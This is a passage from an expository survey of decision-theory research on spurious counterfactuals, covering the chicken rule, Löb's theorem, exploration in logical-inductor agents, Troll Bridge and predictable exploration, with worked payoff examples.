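2. Then S also proves that the agent does not take the $10, and so proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing".
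3. The agent finds that proof before any proof that gives the $10 another value.
4. The agent therefore values the $5 at 5 and the $10 at 0, and takes the $5.

So if P is provable, P is true. If S can prove this, then by Löb's theorem S proves P, and the agent takes the $5. The argument depends on the third step, which S can prove only with enough information about the order of the agent's search. If S could always prove that step, it could also prove by the same argument that the agent takes the $10, and S would be inconsistent.

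In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012, writing as cousin_it) credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem and works through an example. The agent checks a proof supplied by a separate program and, if the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, takes that action. The separate program searches only for a proof of the statement "taking the $5 pays 5, and not taking it pays at most 5". If such a proof exists, the agent takes the $5, which makes the second half of the statement true because the case of not taking it never occurs. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable. Because the proof is valid, the agent finds no error when checking it and gets $5 less than it could have.

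That program is malicious, since it ignores the natural proofs, but a search can also go wrong by accident. Suppose U performs a long calculation before paying out the $10. The genuine proof about the $10 has to follow the calculation, which makes it longer, while the spurious proof can skip the calculation. If the designer has the agent look first at actions with short proofs, the agent may then find the spurious one.

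### The rule and why it works

Vladimir Nesov's remedy makes the agent check whether S rules out any of its actions before it compares payoffs. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, Nesov recalled formulating it in April 2011 as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev's version of the agent works as follows:

1. For each action *a*, check whether S proves that A ≠ *a*. If it does, take *a* at once.
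2. For each action *a*, find a number *u* such that S proves "if A = *a*, then U = *u*". If some action has no such number, stop without an answer.
3. Take the action with the highest *u*.

The first step is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". A search for a proof that doesn't exist would never end, so Slepnev gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. The agent uses it only to check whether an exhaustive search for a particular proof would succeed. No real computer could contain a halting oracle, but Slepnev wanted to define good choice precisely, not to write usable software.

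If S proves that the agent will not take the $10, the first step makes the agent take it, so S has proved something false. (If S rules out both actions, the agent takes whichever it checks first, and S has still proved something false.) A sound S therefore never rules out any available action, so the agent never acts on the first step. The step prevents such proofs just by being in the agent's code, because the code determines what S can prove.

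This also removes the spurious values. If S proved both that taking the $10 pays 10 and that taking it pays nothing, it could combine the two proofs to show that the agent cannot take the $10, because U has only one value. A sound S never proves that, so it proves at most one payoff for each action. S does prove the genuine payoffs of 5 and 10, because they follow from U's code alone, so the agent takes the $10 whatever order it searches in.

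### The agent in Newcomb's problem

Slepnev writes Newcomb's problem as a short program, U, that runs the agent twice. The first run is the prediction, which determines whether U fills the closed box, and the second is the actual choice.

S can prove from this code that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. Both runs use the same deterministic program and must agree, so the proof needs no information about how the agent decides. The payoffs of $0 and $1,001,000, which a CDT agent would consider, therefore never arise. Suppose S also proved that taking one box pays $42. The two payoffs for one box would contradict each other, so S would prove that the agent does not take one box. The chicken rule would then make the agent take one box, so S would be unsound. The agent therefore finds only the two genuine payoffs and takes one box.

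The same proof works for a prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents with identical payoffs. The agent doesn't need to be told which part of U is its copy. If someone rewrites U in a form that S can prove equivalent, the agent will reach the same decision.

### Who can still foresee the choice?

The predictor in Slepnev's program is never wrong, although S cannot prove what the agent will do. The agent's policy is deterministic, and the predictor learns the choice by running the agent with its oracle. S can't prove that the agent takes one box or that it takes both, because either proof would rule out the other action, and the chicken rule would then make the agent take that action.

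A mathematician can also predict the choice without running anything. The proof that the agent takes one box assumes that S is sound. If S is Peano arithmetic, it cannot prove this, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove even its own consistency. But ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, so a mathematician using ZFC can complete the proof. Giving the agent ZFC as its own system would stop a predictor that uses ZFC, but not one that uses a suitable stronger system.

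Like a pseudorandom generator, the agent is deterministic but hides its choice from some observers, namely those who lack the axioms needed to prove what it will do. It hides its choice much less well than a pseudorandom generator does, because the chicken rule only stops these observers from proving the choice, and they can still make a good guess. An observer limited to S can see that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, and correctly guess that the agent will take one.

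The chicken rule therefore can't replace a coin. In Death in Damascus, S proves that the agent dies whichever city it chooses. However the agent breaks the tie, a Death who can run its program can predict the choice and will be waiting in that city. If the agent chose by flipping a coin that Death couldn't predict, it would survive half the time.

Because the agent is deterministic, it acts the same way as its copies. Several readers suggested giving the agent a small chance of acting at random, which would also stop S from ruling out any action. Slepnev replied that the copies would then all need the same random draw. If they drew separately, the agent would reason much like a CDT agent, and arranging a shared draw would amount to telling the agent where its copies are.

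The rule can also cost the agent money. Suppose Newcomb's predictor fills the closed box only if it finds a proof in S that the agent will take one box. No such proof exists for a chicken-rule agent with a sound S, so the box is empty. A one-line program that always takes one box would get the million.

A predictor with more axioms than the agent cannot always predict the agent's choice, either. Let PA+1 be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers a proof-searching agent that uses only systems well below PA+100. The payoff for one of its actions depends on whether PA+100 can prove that it takes the other. PA+100 fails to predict the agent because it cannot rule out its own inconsistency, and the agent would act differently if PA+100 were inconsistent.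 The post suggests a predictor that has Peano arithmetic plus every true statement of the form "this search never succeeds", which a halting oracle can provide.

### Evading other predictors, without an oracle

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) describes the chicken rule as one use of a more general trick, in which an agent simulates a predictor and, if the predictor reaches a conclusion about what the agent will do, does something else. The usual proof that no program can solve the halting problem uses the same trick. An agent can use it against another party's predictor if it knows how the predictor works and has enough computing power to finish the simulation. The predictor isn't necessarily wrong, since it may never reach a conclusion. The trick doesn't work against a predictor too powerful for the agent to simulate.

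The trick also gives a version of the chicken rule that an ordinary computer could run. An agent without an oracle needs to avoid predicting its own choice only until it has chosen. If the genuine proofs are at most *L* long and the agent goes through proofs in order of length, it will have decided by the time it reaches length *L*. If there were also a spurious proof no longer than *L*, combining it with the genuine one would give a proof in S, only slightly longer than 2*L*, that the agent won't take the action. So if S is sound, an agent is safe from spurious values if it first checks all proofs up to this length and contradicts any prediction of its own action that it finds.

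The designer has to know *L* in advance. A commenter noted that the length of the check is part of the agent's code, so increasing it might also lengthen the genuine proofs. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, where the proofs depend only on U's code, but Nesov agreed that it could happen elsewhere.

Nesov's paper also distinguishes predicting an action outright from predicting it conditionally. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent needs to prove "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates", which it can do without being able to prove "I cooperate". If everything about the agents were unpredictable, they couldn't cooperate, and both would be worse off.

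A harder case is a version of Newcomb's problem with a powerful agent and a weak predictor. The agent can simulate the predictor, learn whether the closed box is full, and take both boxes either way. A predictor that anticipates this leaves the box empty. Nesov suggests that the agent should take both boxes if, early in its reasoning, it infers that the predictor expects one-boxing. A correct predictor could then expect one-boxing only if the agent didn't infer this expectation early, and the agent might be simple enough for the predictor to predict. Nesov left the proof open. Wei Dai, who originated UDT, asked how an agent would know which parts of the world to make unpredictable to itself, and Nesov replied that the post did not offer a complete decision procedure.

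### Searching from the best outcome down

Benson-Tilsen examines agents that have an oracle but no chicken rule, and that know their own search order. For each action, the agent checks a list of possible payoffs in order and records the first one that S can prove. If S proves that the agent won't take the action, every payoff is provable, so the agent records the first on the list. The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and the first entry on each list.

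In the choice between $5 and $10, suppose the list for the $5 starts with 5 and the list for the $10 starts with 0. If S proved that the agent doesn't take the $10, the agent would record 5 and 0 and take the $5. By Löb's theorem, S does prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent takes the $5. If both lists start with 10, the same proof would make the agent record 10, the highest possible payoff, for the $10. No such proof can exist if S is sound, so the agent takes the $10.

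Benson-Tilsen proves that starting every list with the highest possible payoff is the only search order that guarantees the best result for agents of this kind. An agent that searches in this order needs no separate chicken rule, because ruling out an action would make that action appear to have the highest possible payoff.

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein apply the same idea to all actions at once. Their agent starts with the best outcome and looks for an action that provably leads to it. If there is none, it tries the next best outcome, and so on. In a prisoner's dilemma against its copy, it finds no proof that either action lets it exploit the other player. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to mutual cooperation, so it cooperates.

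Later versions use provability logic, the logic of what formal systems can prove, and also have no explicit chicken rule. In problems with finitely many actions and outcomes, an ordinary program can calculate what the agent does.

An agent can also avoid the explicit rule by searching for lower bounds. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* describes a time-limited version that looks for proofs that an action pays at least some amount, then takes the action with the highest proven minimum. Given enough time in Newcomb's problem, it proves that taking one box pays at least $1,000,000. If the proof system is sound, the agent receives at least the minimum it acted on, so it must take one box. Slepnev and Nesov had started with time-limited agents and introduced the oracle to avoid choosing an arbitrary limit.

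The best-first method can fail when it evaluates a program other than the agent. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always chooses "low", and ask which action would have been best for it. The true payoffs are 3 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "low". S easily proves that the program doesn't choose "medium", and therefore that choosing "medium" would yield 3. If the search checks "medium" before "high", it returns "medium" as the best action. The chicken rule can't help because the program doesn't follow it.

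### Wrong answers without a ruled-out action

Even when S rules out none of the agent's actions, the agent can misjudge their consequences. Suppose an agent can take $5 or press a button. The button pays nothing if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't press it, and $10 otherwise. Any agent that presses gets $10, because Peano arithmetic is sound and so cannot have proved that the agent wouldn't press. Yet a best-first agent using Peano arithmetic takes the $5.

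This is another consequence of Löb's theorem. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that pressing pays nothing. The agent would press only if it found a proof that pressing pays $10 or $5. That proof and the proof that pressing pays nothing would together show that the agent doesn't press, and in that case the button does pay nothing. So if Peano arithmetic proves that pressing pays nothing, then pressing pays nothing. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves that pressing pays nothing.

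The agent has in effect judged pressing the button by an impossible case, in which it presses because Peano arithmetic proves it won't. Critics of Nozick's clause could object that this problem is unfair too, since the payoff depends on what one can prove about the agent as well as what it does. Troll Bridge, in which a troll destroys a bridge if an agent crosses it for a bad reason, raises a similar difficulty.

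The order in which the chicken rule checks actions can also matter. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma and are identical except that one checks defection first and the other checks cooperation first. Neither would ever act on the rule, but S cannot prove this, because S cannot prove its own consistency. If S were inconsistent, each agent would take the first action it checked, so one would defect and the other cooperate. S therefore cannot prove that they act alike. The agent that checks defection first fails to find a payoff for every action, so it stops without an answer, although either agent would have cooperated with an exact copy of itself.

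A later objection concerns facts that accompany the choice. Suppose an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose and no other, and a brain scan shows that it will picture 5. If the agent took the $10, it would have to picture 10, which contradicts the scan. From this contradiction, S can derive any payoff for the $10. According to the objection, the chicken rule doesn't help because the agent has only proved something about its mental images.

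This is mistaken for an agent with an oracle. The contradiction is itself a proof that the agent doesn't take the $10, so the chicken rule makes the agent take it, and the scan is wrong. The example instead shows that nobody can add a true scan result to S if such an agent's choice follows from it, and the same goes for a perfect predictor's forecast. An agent with a limited search might still find a spurious payoff before it finds the contradiction. The broader objection also stands, since the rule prevents one kind of contradiction without explaining what "if I took the $10" should mean.

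### Deliberate ignorance

Benson-Tilsen finds it unappealing that the agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself, and is unsure whether an agent able to rewrite its own code would keep the chicken rule. The result about search orders suggests that an agent with access to every logical consequence of its beliefs may be unable to avoid some ignorance of itself. This is a reason to study agents that are uncertain about logic and assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

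These agents face an equivalent of spurious counterfactuals. An agent that is certain it won't take an action gives that action probability 0, so its expected payoff conditional on taking the action is undefined. The most direct version of the chicken rule would have the agent take any such action at once, but Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework this may make the action's probability only infinitesimal. Epsilon-exploration, the usual probabilistic counterpart of the rule, instead gives every action a small positive probability.

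## What can an agent learn from exploring at random when others predict it?

An agent that assigns probabilities to its own actions runs into trouble when it becomes nearly certain what it will do. To judge an action, it calculates its expected payoff on the condition that it takes that action. If *U* is the payoff and *A* the action taken, this is

E(*U* given *A* = *a*) = E(*U*, counted only when *A* = *a*) / P(*A* = *a*).

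The result is undefined at probability 0, and at small probabilities the division magnifies any error in the numerator. Suppose an agent choosing between $5 and $10 assigns probability 0.001 to taking the $10. The numerator should be one cent, and dividing by 0.001 gives the correct value of $10. But if the numerator is 0.6 cents too low, the result falls to $4 and the agent takes the $5. At probability 0.1, the same error would change the result by only six cents. *Musings on Exploration* (Diffractor, 2018) stresses that this problem affects all unlikely actions, not only those with probability 0.

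The mistake can also last forever, because an agent that avoids the $10 never finds out what taking it pays. Epsilon-exploration deals with both problems by making the agent take each action with a small probability ε, whatever the action's estimated value. No action's probability then falls to zero, and the agent keeps collecting evidence about all of them.

### Two agents built on a logical inductor

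A logical inductor works like a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price serves as the inductor's probability that it is. Simple programs trade the shares, and by definition no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. For example, if nobody has a quick way to predict some very distant digits of π, the inductor learns to give each a 10 per cent chance of being a 7 long before it can compute them.

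An agent can use these probabilities to estimate the reward from each action. It usually faces an endless series of similar problems, and the market trades for one more day before each problem, so earlier results can inform later choices.

Without exploration, such an agent can take the $5 in every round. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) imagines a trader that starts with most of the money in the market. It buys contracts that keep the estimated value of taking the $5 correct and the estimated value of taking the $10 at zero. If the agent doesn't take the action a contract is about, the trader gets its money back. The agent takes the $5, so the trader gets a refund on the $10 contracts and loses nothing on the $5 contracts, which were accurate. It then does the same in the next round.

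This is the market's version of a spurious counterfactual. A reply in the discussion of *Two Major Obstacles* notes that the payoffs here are easy to prove, so an inductor that gave probability 1 to everything already proved would choose correctly. But the example stands in for harder problems, in which the agent has to learn the payoffs from experience.

The two standard agents explore whenever a self-referential statement is true. Each day's statement, *S*, amounts to "today the inductor gives *S* a probability below ε". This probability is also the price at which traders buy and sell *S*. If the price is below ε, *S* is true and buyers profit. If it is ε or more, *S* is false and sellers profit. The price therefore stays close to ε, and *S* is true on about a fraction ε of days. No efficient trader can pick out these days in advance, or it could profit without limit. The exploration is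 thus pseudorandom to the inductor and to any predictor with no more computing power. But the calculation is deterministic, so a predictor that could run the inductor far enough would know exactly when the agent will explore.

On exploration rounds, both agents take whichever action they least expect to take when exploring, so they keep trying all of them. On other rounds, they take the action with the highest estimated value. The evidential agent estimates an action's value as its expected payoff given that it takes the action, while the causal agent also conditions on the round being an exploration round. This is meant to work like a randomized trial. A doctor who assigns a drug by lot can measure its effect without the results being skewed by sicker patients being likelier to get it. Similarly, the causal agent judges an action by rounds in which its usual reasons for acting did not affect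 its choice.

If the payoff depends only on the action, and no two actions have the same payoff, both agents learn to take the best one. More generally, once an agent has settled on one action, it takes the others only when exploring, so both ways of estimating give the same values for those. The estimates can differ only for the action it has settled on, and only if that action's payoff is different when the agent chooses it deliberately than when it explores. For problems where the payoff depends smoothly on the action and its probability, there is an unproven conjecture that the two agents can settle on the same mixed strategies.

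This makes the evidential agent behave less like EDT than one might expect. The inductor has access to the probability of each of the agent's actions, so the action itself gives no further evidence about a predictor that has access only to the same probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, both agents learn to take two boxes against such a predictor and one box against a perfect predictor.

### When the predictor cannot tell that the agent is exploring

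Garrabrant's main example adds a predictor to the choice between $5 and $10. The agent keeps what it takes and also receives $100 times the probability the predictor assigned to the agent taking the $5. The predictor uses the same inductor as the agent, so it cannot tell when the agent will explore. If the agent takes the $5 with probability *p*, its average payoff is $10 + $95*p*, so the ex ante optimal policy is to take the $5 every time.

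The table shows what the agent observes if it takes its less usual action in one round out of 100.

| Agent's habit | Payoff when it takes $5 | Payoff when it takes $10 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take $5 in 99 rounds of 100 | $104 | $109 | $104.05 |
| Take $10 in 99 rounds of 100 | $6 | $11 | $10.95 |

Whatever its habit, the agent observes that taking the $10 pays $5 more, so it learns to take the $10, and its average payoff falls by about $93. The observations are accurate, but they show what happens when the agent takes the $10 and the predictor doesn't expect it. Once the agent takes the $10 habitually, the predictor expects it.

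The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. As long as the agent usually cooperates, the imitator usually does too. The imitator can't predict when the agent will defect to explore, so the agent averages nearly 3 from those defections and learns to defect. The imitator then learns to expect defection and defects as well, so both players get about 1. When the agent explores by cooperating, it now gets almost nothing, so exploration gives it no reason to return to cooperation.

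Decision theorists call the version of Newcomb's problem that Nesov considered, with a powerful agent and a weak predictor, "agent simulates predictor". Stiennon (2018), in *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, sets the payoff at

$1,000,000 × (the probability of one-boxing according to the inductor a day earlier) + $1,000 if the agent takes both boxes.

An agent that usually takes one box will find that taking both when it explores pays about $1,001,000, because the weaker inductor didn't predict it. The agent therefore learns to take both boxes and loses most of the million. Bell and colleagues prove a related limit, that reinforcement learners that estimate the value of each action can converge only to ratifiable policies.

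### When the predictor foresees the exploration

A more powerful predictor can remove this error. If it predicts every exploratory choice in Garrabrant's example, taking the $5 pays $105 and taking the $10 pays $10, so the agent learns to take the $5. But such a predictor causes other problems.

In Garrabrant's second obstacle, a fair coin is flipped before each choice between $5 and $10, and the agent sees the result but the predictor does not. The agent keeps what it takes, and on heads it also gets $100 multiplied by the probability the predictor assigns to it taking the $5 on tails. The best policy is to take the $10 on heads and the $5 on tails, which earns $110 and $5, or $57.50 on average. But after seeing heads, the agent cannot change what it would have done on tails, and after seeing tails, it gets no bonus. It therefore learns to take the $10 either way and earns only $10. Garrabrant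 compares this to poker, where a player with a good hand benefits from how they would have played a bad one.

More exploration doesn't help, because the agent compares actions only after it has seen the coin. An agent that could choose a policy before the toss would solve the problem easily. Garrabrant explains that a Bayesian agent could go back to its prior, the probabilities it held before it saw the coin, but that a logical inductor has no such fixed starting point.

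In a case known as XOR blackmail, even the causal agent mistakes a sign of good news for a cause of it. Each round has a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that costs the agent 2 units. Someone who can foresee both the disaster and the agent's response sends a letter demanding 1 unit if either the disaster is happening or the agent will pay, but not both. So when the agent gets a letter, there is never a disaster if it explores by paying and always one if it explores by refusing. It concludes that paying is better, although paying doesn't prevent the disaster. An agent that always pays gets a letter in every round without a disaster and loses 1.01 units a round on average, compared with 0.02 for an agent that always refuses.

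The causal agent's version of a randomized trial fails here because the blackmailer can predict the agent's exploration. Similarly, someone who knows which patients will get a drug can use that knowledge to choose who enters the trial and make a useless drug look effective.

Some exploring agents lose a reward because of the rule that makes them explore. Suppose an agent takes a different action whenever its probability for an action exceeds 1 − ε, and it faces a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A perfect predictor puts in the million only if the agent, on seeing it, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent therefore takes one box every time it sees the million, and the inductor grows more confident that it will. Once this confidence passes 1 − ε, the rule would make the agent take both boxes if it saw the million. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty,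 so after a finite number of successes the agent never sees the million again.

### A troll that punishes exploring

In the Troll Bridge problem, the environment reacts to whether the agent is exploring. The agent can stay on its side of a river and get 0.5, or cross a bridge to get 1. If it crosses because of an exploration step, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

Suppose the agent explores in 1 per cent of rounds and crosses in half of those. If it usually stays, it crosses only when exploring, so every crossing it observes yields a reward of 0 and it has no reason to change. If it usually crosses, about 99.5 per cent of its crossings are deliberate, so the evidential agent values crossing at about 0.995 and keeps crossing. The evidential agent can therefore settle into either habit, depending on its initial estimates. The causal agent considers only exploratory crossings,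 all of which end in an explosion, so it learns to stay even if it started by crossing successfully.

Diffractor considers the problem unfair because a similar troll could defeat almost any method of exploring. Some learning algorithms overestimate the value of actions they have seldom tried, and others add a bonus for the information an action would bring. A troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because of the overestimate or the bonus. It could do the same to a human who crosses because they feel like trying something unusual. Such a troll sabotages the experiments that learning about causes depends heavily on.

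Diffractor suggests Thompson sampling as a possible exception. An agent using this method draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, so it has no separate exploration step for the troll to detect. But Diffractor accepted a reader's reply that the draw is itself random, so a troll could punish the agent for crossing whenever crossing isn't the action the agent ranks highest.

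### The bridge for an agent that relies on proofs

The problem began as a puzzle about proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that crosses a bridge only if Peano arithmetic proves that crossing pays the full amount (the paper's payoffs are ten times those used here). The bridge collapses if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so crossing is safe. But the agent does not cross, and it can prove that crossing would have destroyed the bridge.

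In *Troll Bridge*, Demski (2019) credits the result to Sam Eisenstat. The proof applies Löb's theorem to the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves the statement, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent's code lets it cross only if Peano arithmetic proves that crossing pays 1.
3. Peano arithmetic then proves that crossing pays both 0 and 1, and so proves that the agent does not cross.
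4. But the agent does cross, and Peano arithmetic can prove this by following the program. It is therefore inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.

So if the statement is provable, it is true. Peano arithmetic proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves the statement, and the agent stays.

The decision not to cross is defensible. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on its proofs can't show that the bridge is safe. Demski objects to the reasoning, because the agent is certain that crossing would lead to disaster, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent, when it should be unsure what would happen.

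Failing to cross is harder to excuse in an agent that weighs probabilities. Suppose the agent gives probability 0 to anything it can refute. It also follows a version of the chicken rule, crossing if it ever gives crossing probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if they are equal. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent could prove that crossing pays 0, its payoff comparison would make it stay, so only the chicken rule could make it cross. The troll would then destroy the bridge, and crossing would pay 0. Löb's theorem therefore applies as before, so the agent can prove that crossing pays 0, and it stays.

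This agent should cross if it thinks the chance of an explosion is below one half. But it is certain of the explosion, so it never weighs that chance. It would stay even if being blown up were worth 0.499999, barely less than staying.

Exploration doesn't solve the problem for an agent that also reasons about proofs. If the agent could prove that crossing yields 0, it would cross only by exploring or by the chicken rule, and the troll punishes both, so the same proof still works. According to Demski, an agent with a logical inductor might cross for a long time, earning the full payoff on every deliberate crossing, and then stop for good when it finds the proof. Demski leaves out the detailed argument for this case, which is harder because the inductor's beliefs become consistent with logic only in the long run.

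### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was quite sensible when rephrased. If the agent crossed, it would have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the bridge would blow up. An outside observer who knew the code and saw the agent step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion.

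Demski replies that the agent shouldn't judge an action by what taking it would reveal about the agent's sanity. A chess player might see that giving up the queen leads to checkmate in four moves, but reason that only bad players give up their queen, that a bad player would bungle the next three moves, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. This argument is circular, because the player can't call a move foolish before working out its consequences. The reply is more convincing for the agent that weighs probabilities than for the one that demands proof, since the first could have treated the danger as a small risk.

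Another objection is that the result depends on small details of the agent's code. The original argument fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no useful proof. Demski answers that the argument works again if the troll also punishes crossing by default, and that an agent whose good sense depends on an arbitrary default is worrying anyway.

The chicken rule protects agents from spurious counterfactuals in ordinary problems such as the choice between $5 and $10, but it also gives them a reason for acting that a troll can punish. Demski considers spurious counterfactuals a much more common problem than such trolls, so dropping the rule would do more harm than good.

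In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski distinguishes this dilemma from the version for simple learners. A learner that doesn't reason about proofs can cross safely if it starts out optimistic. A troll that also punished crossings without a record of past success would defeat every such learner, but then no agent could ever cross safely, and staying would be sensible. The original puzzle is troubling because the agent never crosses, whatever its initial beliefs, even though it could do so safely.

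Demski's proposed solution gives the agent a separate estimate of what each action would bring about. This estimate need not be derived from the agent's conditional expectations, but it should agree with them in real situations because, Demski argues, a bookmaker could otherwise exploit the difference. Suppose the separate estimate for crossing is 1 and the agent proved "if I cross, I get 0". The proof would lower its conditional expectation but might leave the separate estimate unchanged. The agent would then cross because it expected a good result, the troll would leave the bridge alone, and the argument from Löb's theorem would fail.

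It is hard to make the two estimates agree without forcing them to. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with $1 in one box and $10 at stake in the other, and assumes that its choice cannot affect the prediction. It takes only the second box and gets $10. It concludes that taking both would have paid $11, and nothing that happens in the round can correct this. Demski suspected that such an agent might never learn the true pattern. Conditional bets, which are refunded if the agent does not take the action, would avoid this error, but ordinary ones respond to proofs in the way that stops the agent from crossing in the Troll Bridge problem. In 2021 Demski listed several possible solutions but had not constructed any of them.

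### The cost of never ceasing to explore

Diffractor rejects permanent exploration because some actions are irreversible, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or overwriting one's own code with random data. This is a simpler reason than Troll Bridge. An agent that takes a fatal action with probability 0.001 at each decision has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 decisions, and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000.

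Exploring less and less often reduces the loss without removing it. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017) develops a suggestion by Garrabrant that the share of exploratory rounds should shrink towards zero while their total number grows without limit. An agent that explores with probability 1/*n* in round *n* would explore about 14 times in the first million rounds. If the probability halved every round, the agent would explore only about once in total, and a rich enough trader could keep it away from a good action for ever.

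Even the slower schedule can explore some kinds of problem too rarely. Suppose one kind comes up only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent's total expected exploration on that kind is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is only 1. *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) adds that the guarantee can fail if information about whether the agent explored reaches the market after a long delay, because the traders who should correct the price of exploration may build up unlimited debts in the meantime. A schedule that does guarantee endless exploration will eventually lead the agent into any trap that stays open.

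One reader replied to Diffractor that an inductor-based agent can learn mostly from simpler agents. An agent with vast computing power could simulate a slightly less powerful one facing the same choice, and learn from that agent's experiments. Each agent would then rarely have to explore, even if some agents somewhere explored with disastrous results. Diffractor answered that the standard agents would still explore forever, because they keep running their exploration step even when they have other evidence.

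The alternative is to explore only when the information seems worth the risk. Diffractor's model for this is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and plans for the highest expected reward. It tries something new when it expects the knowledge to increase its later reward. This requires rewards that add up over time, whereas the standard inductor-based agents score each round separately. Also, if AIXI starts out convinced that any departure from some routine leads to hell, it will follow the routine forever and never test the belief. Diffractor suggests that an agent could ask a human early on which dangers are real.

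AIXI doesn't meet the strictest definitions of learning to act optimally, and *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) notes that agents that meet them "die with certainty". The paper therefore judges its own agent only by whether it eventually does as well as AIXI in expectation. Demski's 2021 proposal also relies on exploring for the value of the information, and would need to assume either that the environment contains no traps or that the agent is confident it contains none.

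### Exploring where the predictor can see it

None of this corrects the error in Garrabrant's example, where the agent learns the reward for an action when nobody expects it. In *Predictable Exploration* (2017), Demski asks whether the agent could explore in a way that others foresee. An easily predicted pseudorandom source would allow this, but if the agent can also predict the source, it knows which action it will take and must again divide by a probability close to zero.

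One way around this is to let an early stage of the inductor decide when to explore. Stiennon applies this idea to the agent that simulates its predictor. The early stage cannot predict the exploration, so it can still estimate what each action would pay. By the day before the choice, the inductor is powerful enough to work out whether the agent will explore, and the predictor uses that later stage. When the agent explores by taking two boxes, the predictor expects it and pays almost nothing for one-boxing. The early stage estimates that two boxes pay about $1,000 and one box pays about $1,000,000, so the agent takes one box.

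The drawback is that the agent judges untaken actions with old information. Stiennon adds a bonus of $1,000,000 for two-boxing in about half of all rounds. The agent knows whether the bonus applies when it chooses, but this information isn't available to the predictor or at the early stage. The best plan is to take two boxes only when the bonus applies, which makes the predictor's probability of one-boxing one half. In a round without the bonus, taking one box is then worth $500,000. The early-stage estimate for predictable two-boxing should be $1,000, but it is $501,000 because it still includes a 50 per cent chance of the bonus. Since this outdated estimate is $1,000 higher than the value of taking one box, the agent abandons the plan.

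Stiennon tried to use all the information available at the later stage except information about the exploration, which is unavailable at the early stage. This is simple in the example, where the early stage estimates what taking two boxes would pay with and without the bonus, and the later stage determines which estimate applies. In general, though, the later information may reveal what the agent will do, so Stiennon constructed a new variable meant to keep as much of the information as possible while revealing nothing about the action. This resembles differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics without exposing any individual's data.

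Stiennon presented a theorem that such an agent could do at least as well as any fixed choice of action, but later added a note that the article had "major flaws". The theorem and examples work only with a different measure of how much information the variable keeps. The result also depends heavily on which information is chosen as the starting point, and including plenty of it is not enough. Even in the original version, somebody had to give the agent the right early stage.

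Agents that rely on proofs don't seem to have a similar remedy. Suppose a predictor with limited time fills the closed box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box, using Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. An agent that stopped thinking very early could reason that the predictor will find a short proof of whatever the agent does, and so take one box. But it would have to stop early enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning and late enough to have checked that the predictor makes no mistakes. Demski thinks a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes it very unlikely that such a moment exists. A logical inductor has a better chance, because it can come to trust a stronger system's predictions without proving them sound.

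### Exploring over policies

Even with predictable exploration, an agent learns the wrong lesson in some games. If an agent predictably cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, its opponent can exploit it by defecting, so the agent learns to defect. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent would learn that every predictable move loses, but not that it should mix its moves evenly. Demski therefore suggests exploring policies instead of single actions.

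Demski's example is NicerBot, a policy of cooperating with a slightly higher probability than the agent expects from the other player. An opponent that sees the agent try this policy has a reason to cooperate, because doing so makes the agent more likely to cooperate. The agent then learns that the policy works well and adopts it. Two agents with this policy would also lead each other towards cooperation.

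Not every opponent responds as hoped. The two standard inductor-based agents would defect against NicerBot, since they treat its probability of cooperating as fixed when they choose. A more calculating opponent might also defect until the agent tries something more generous. The opponent would do slightly worse in the short run, but it could teach the agent to be easier to exploit.

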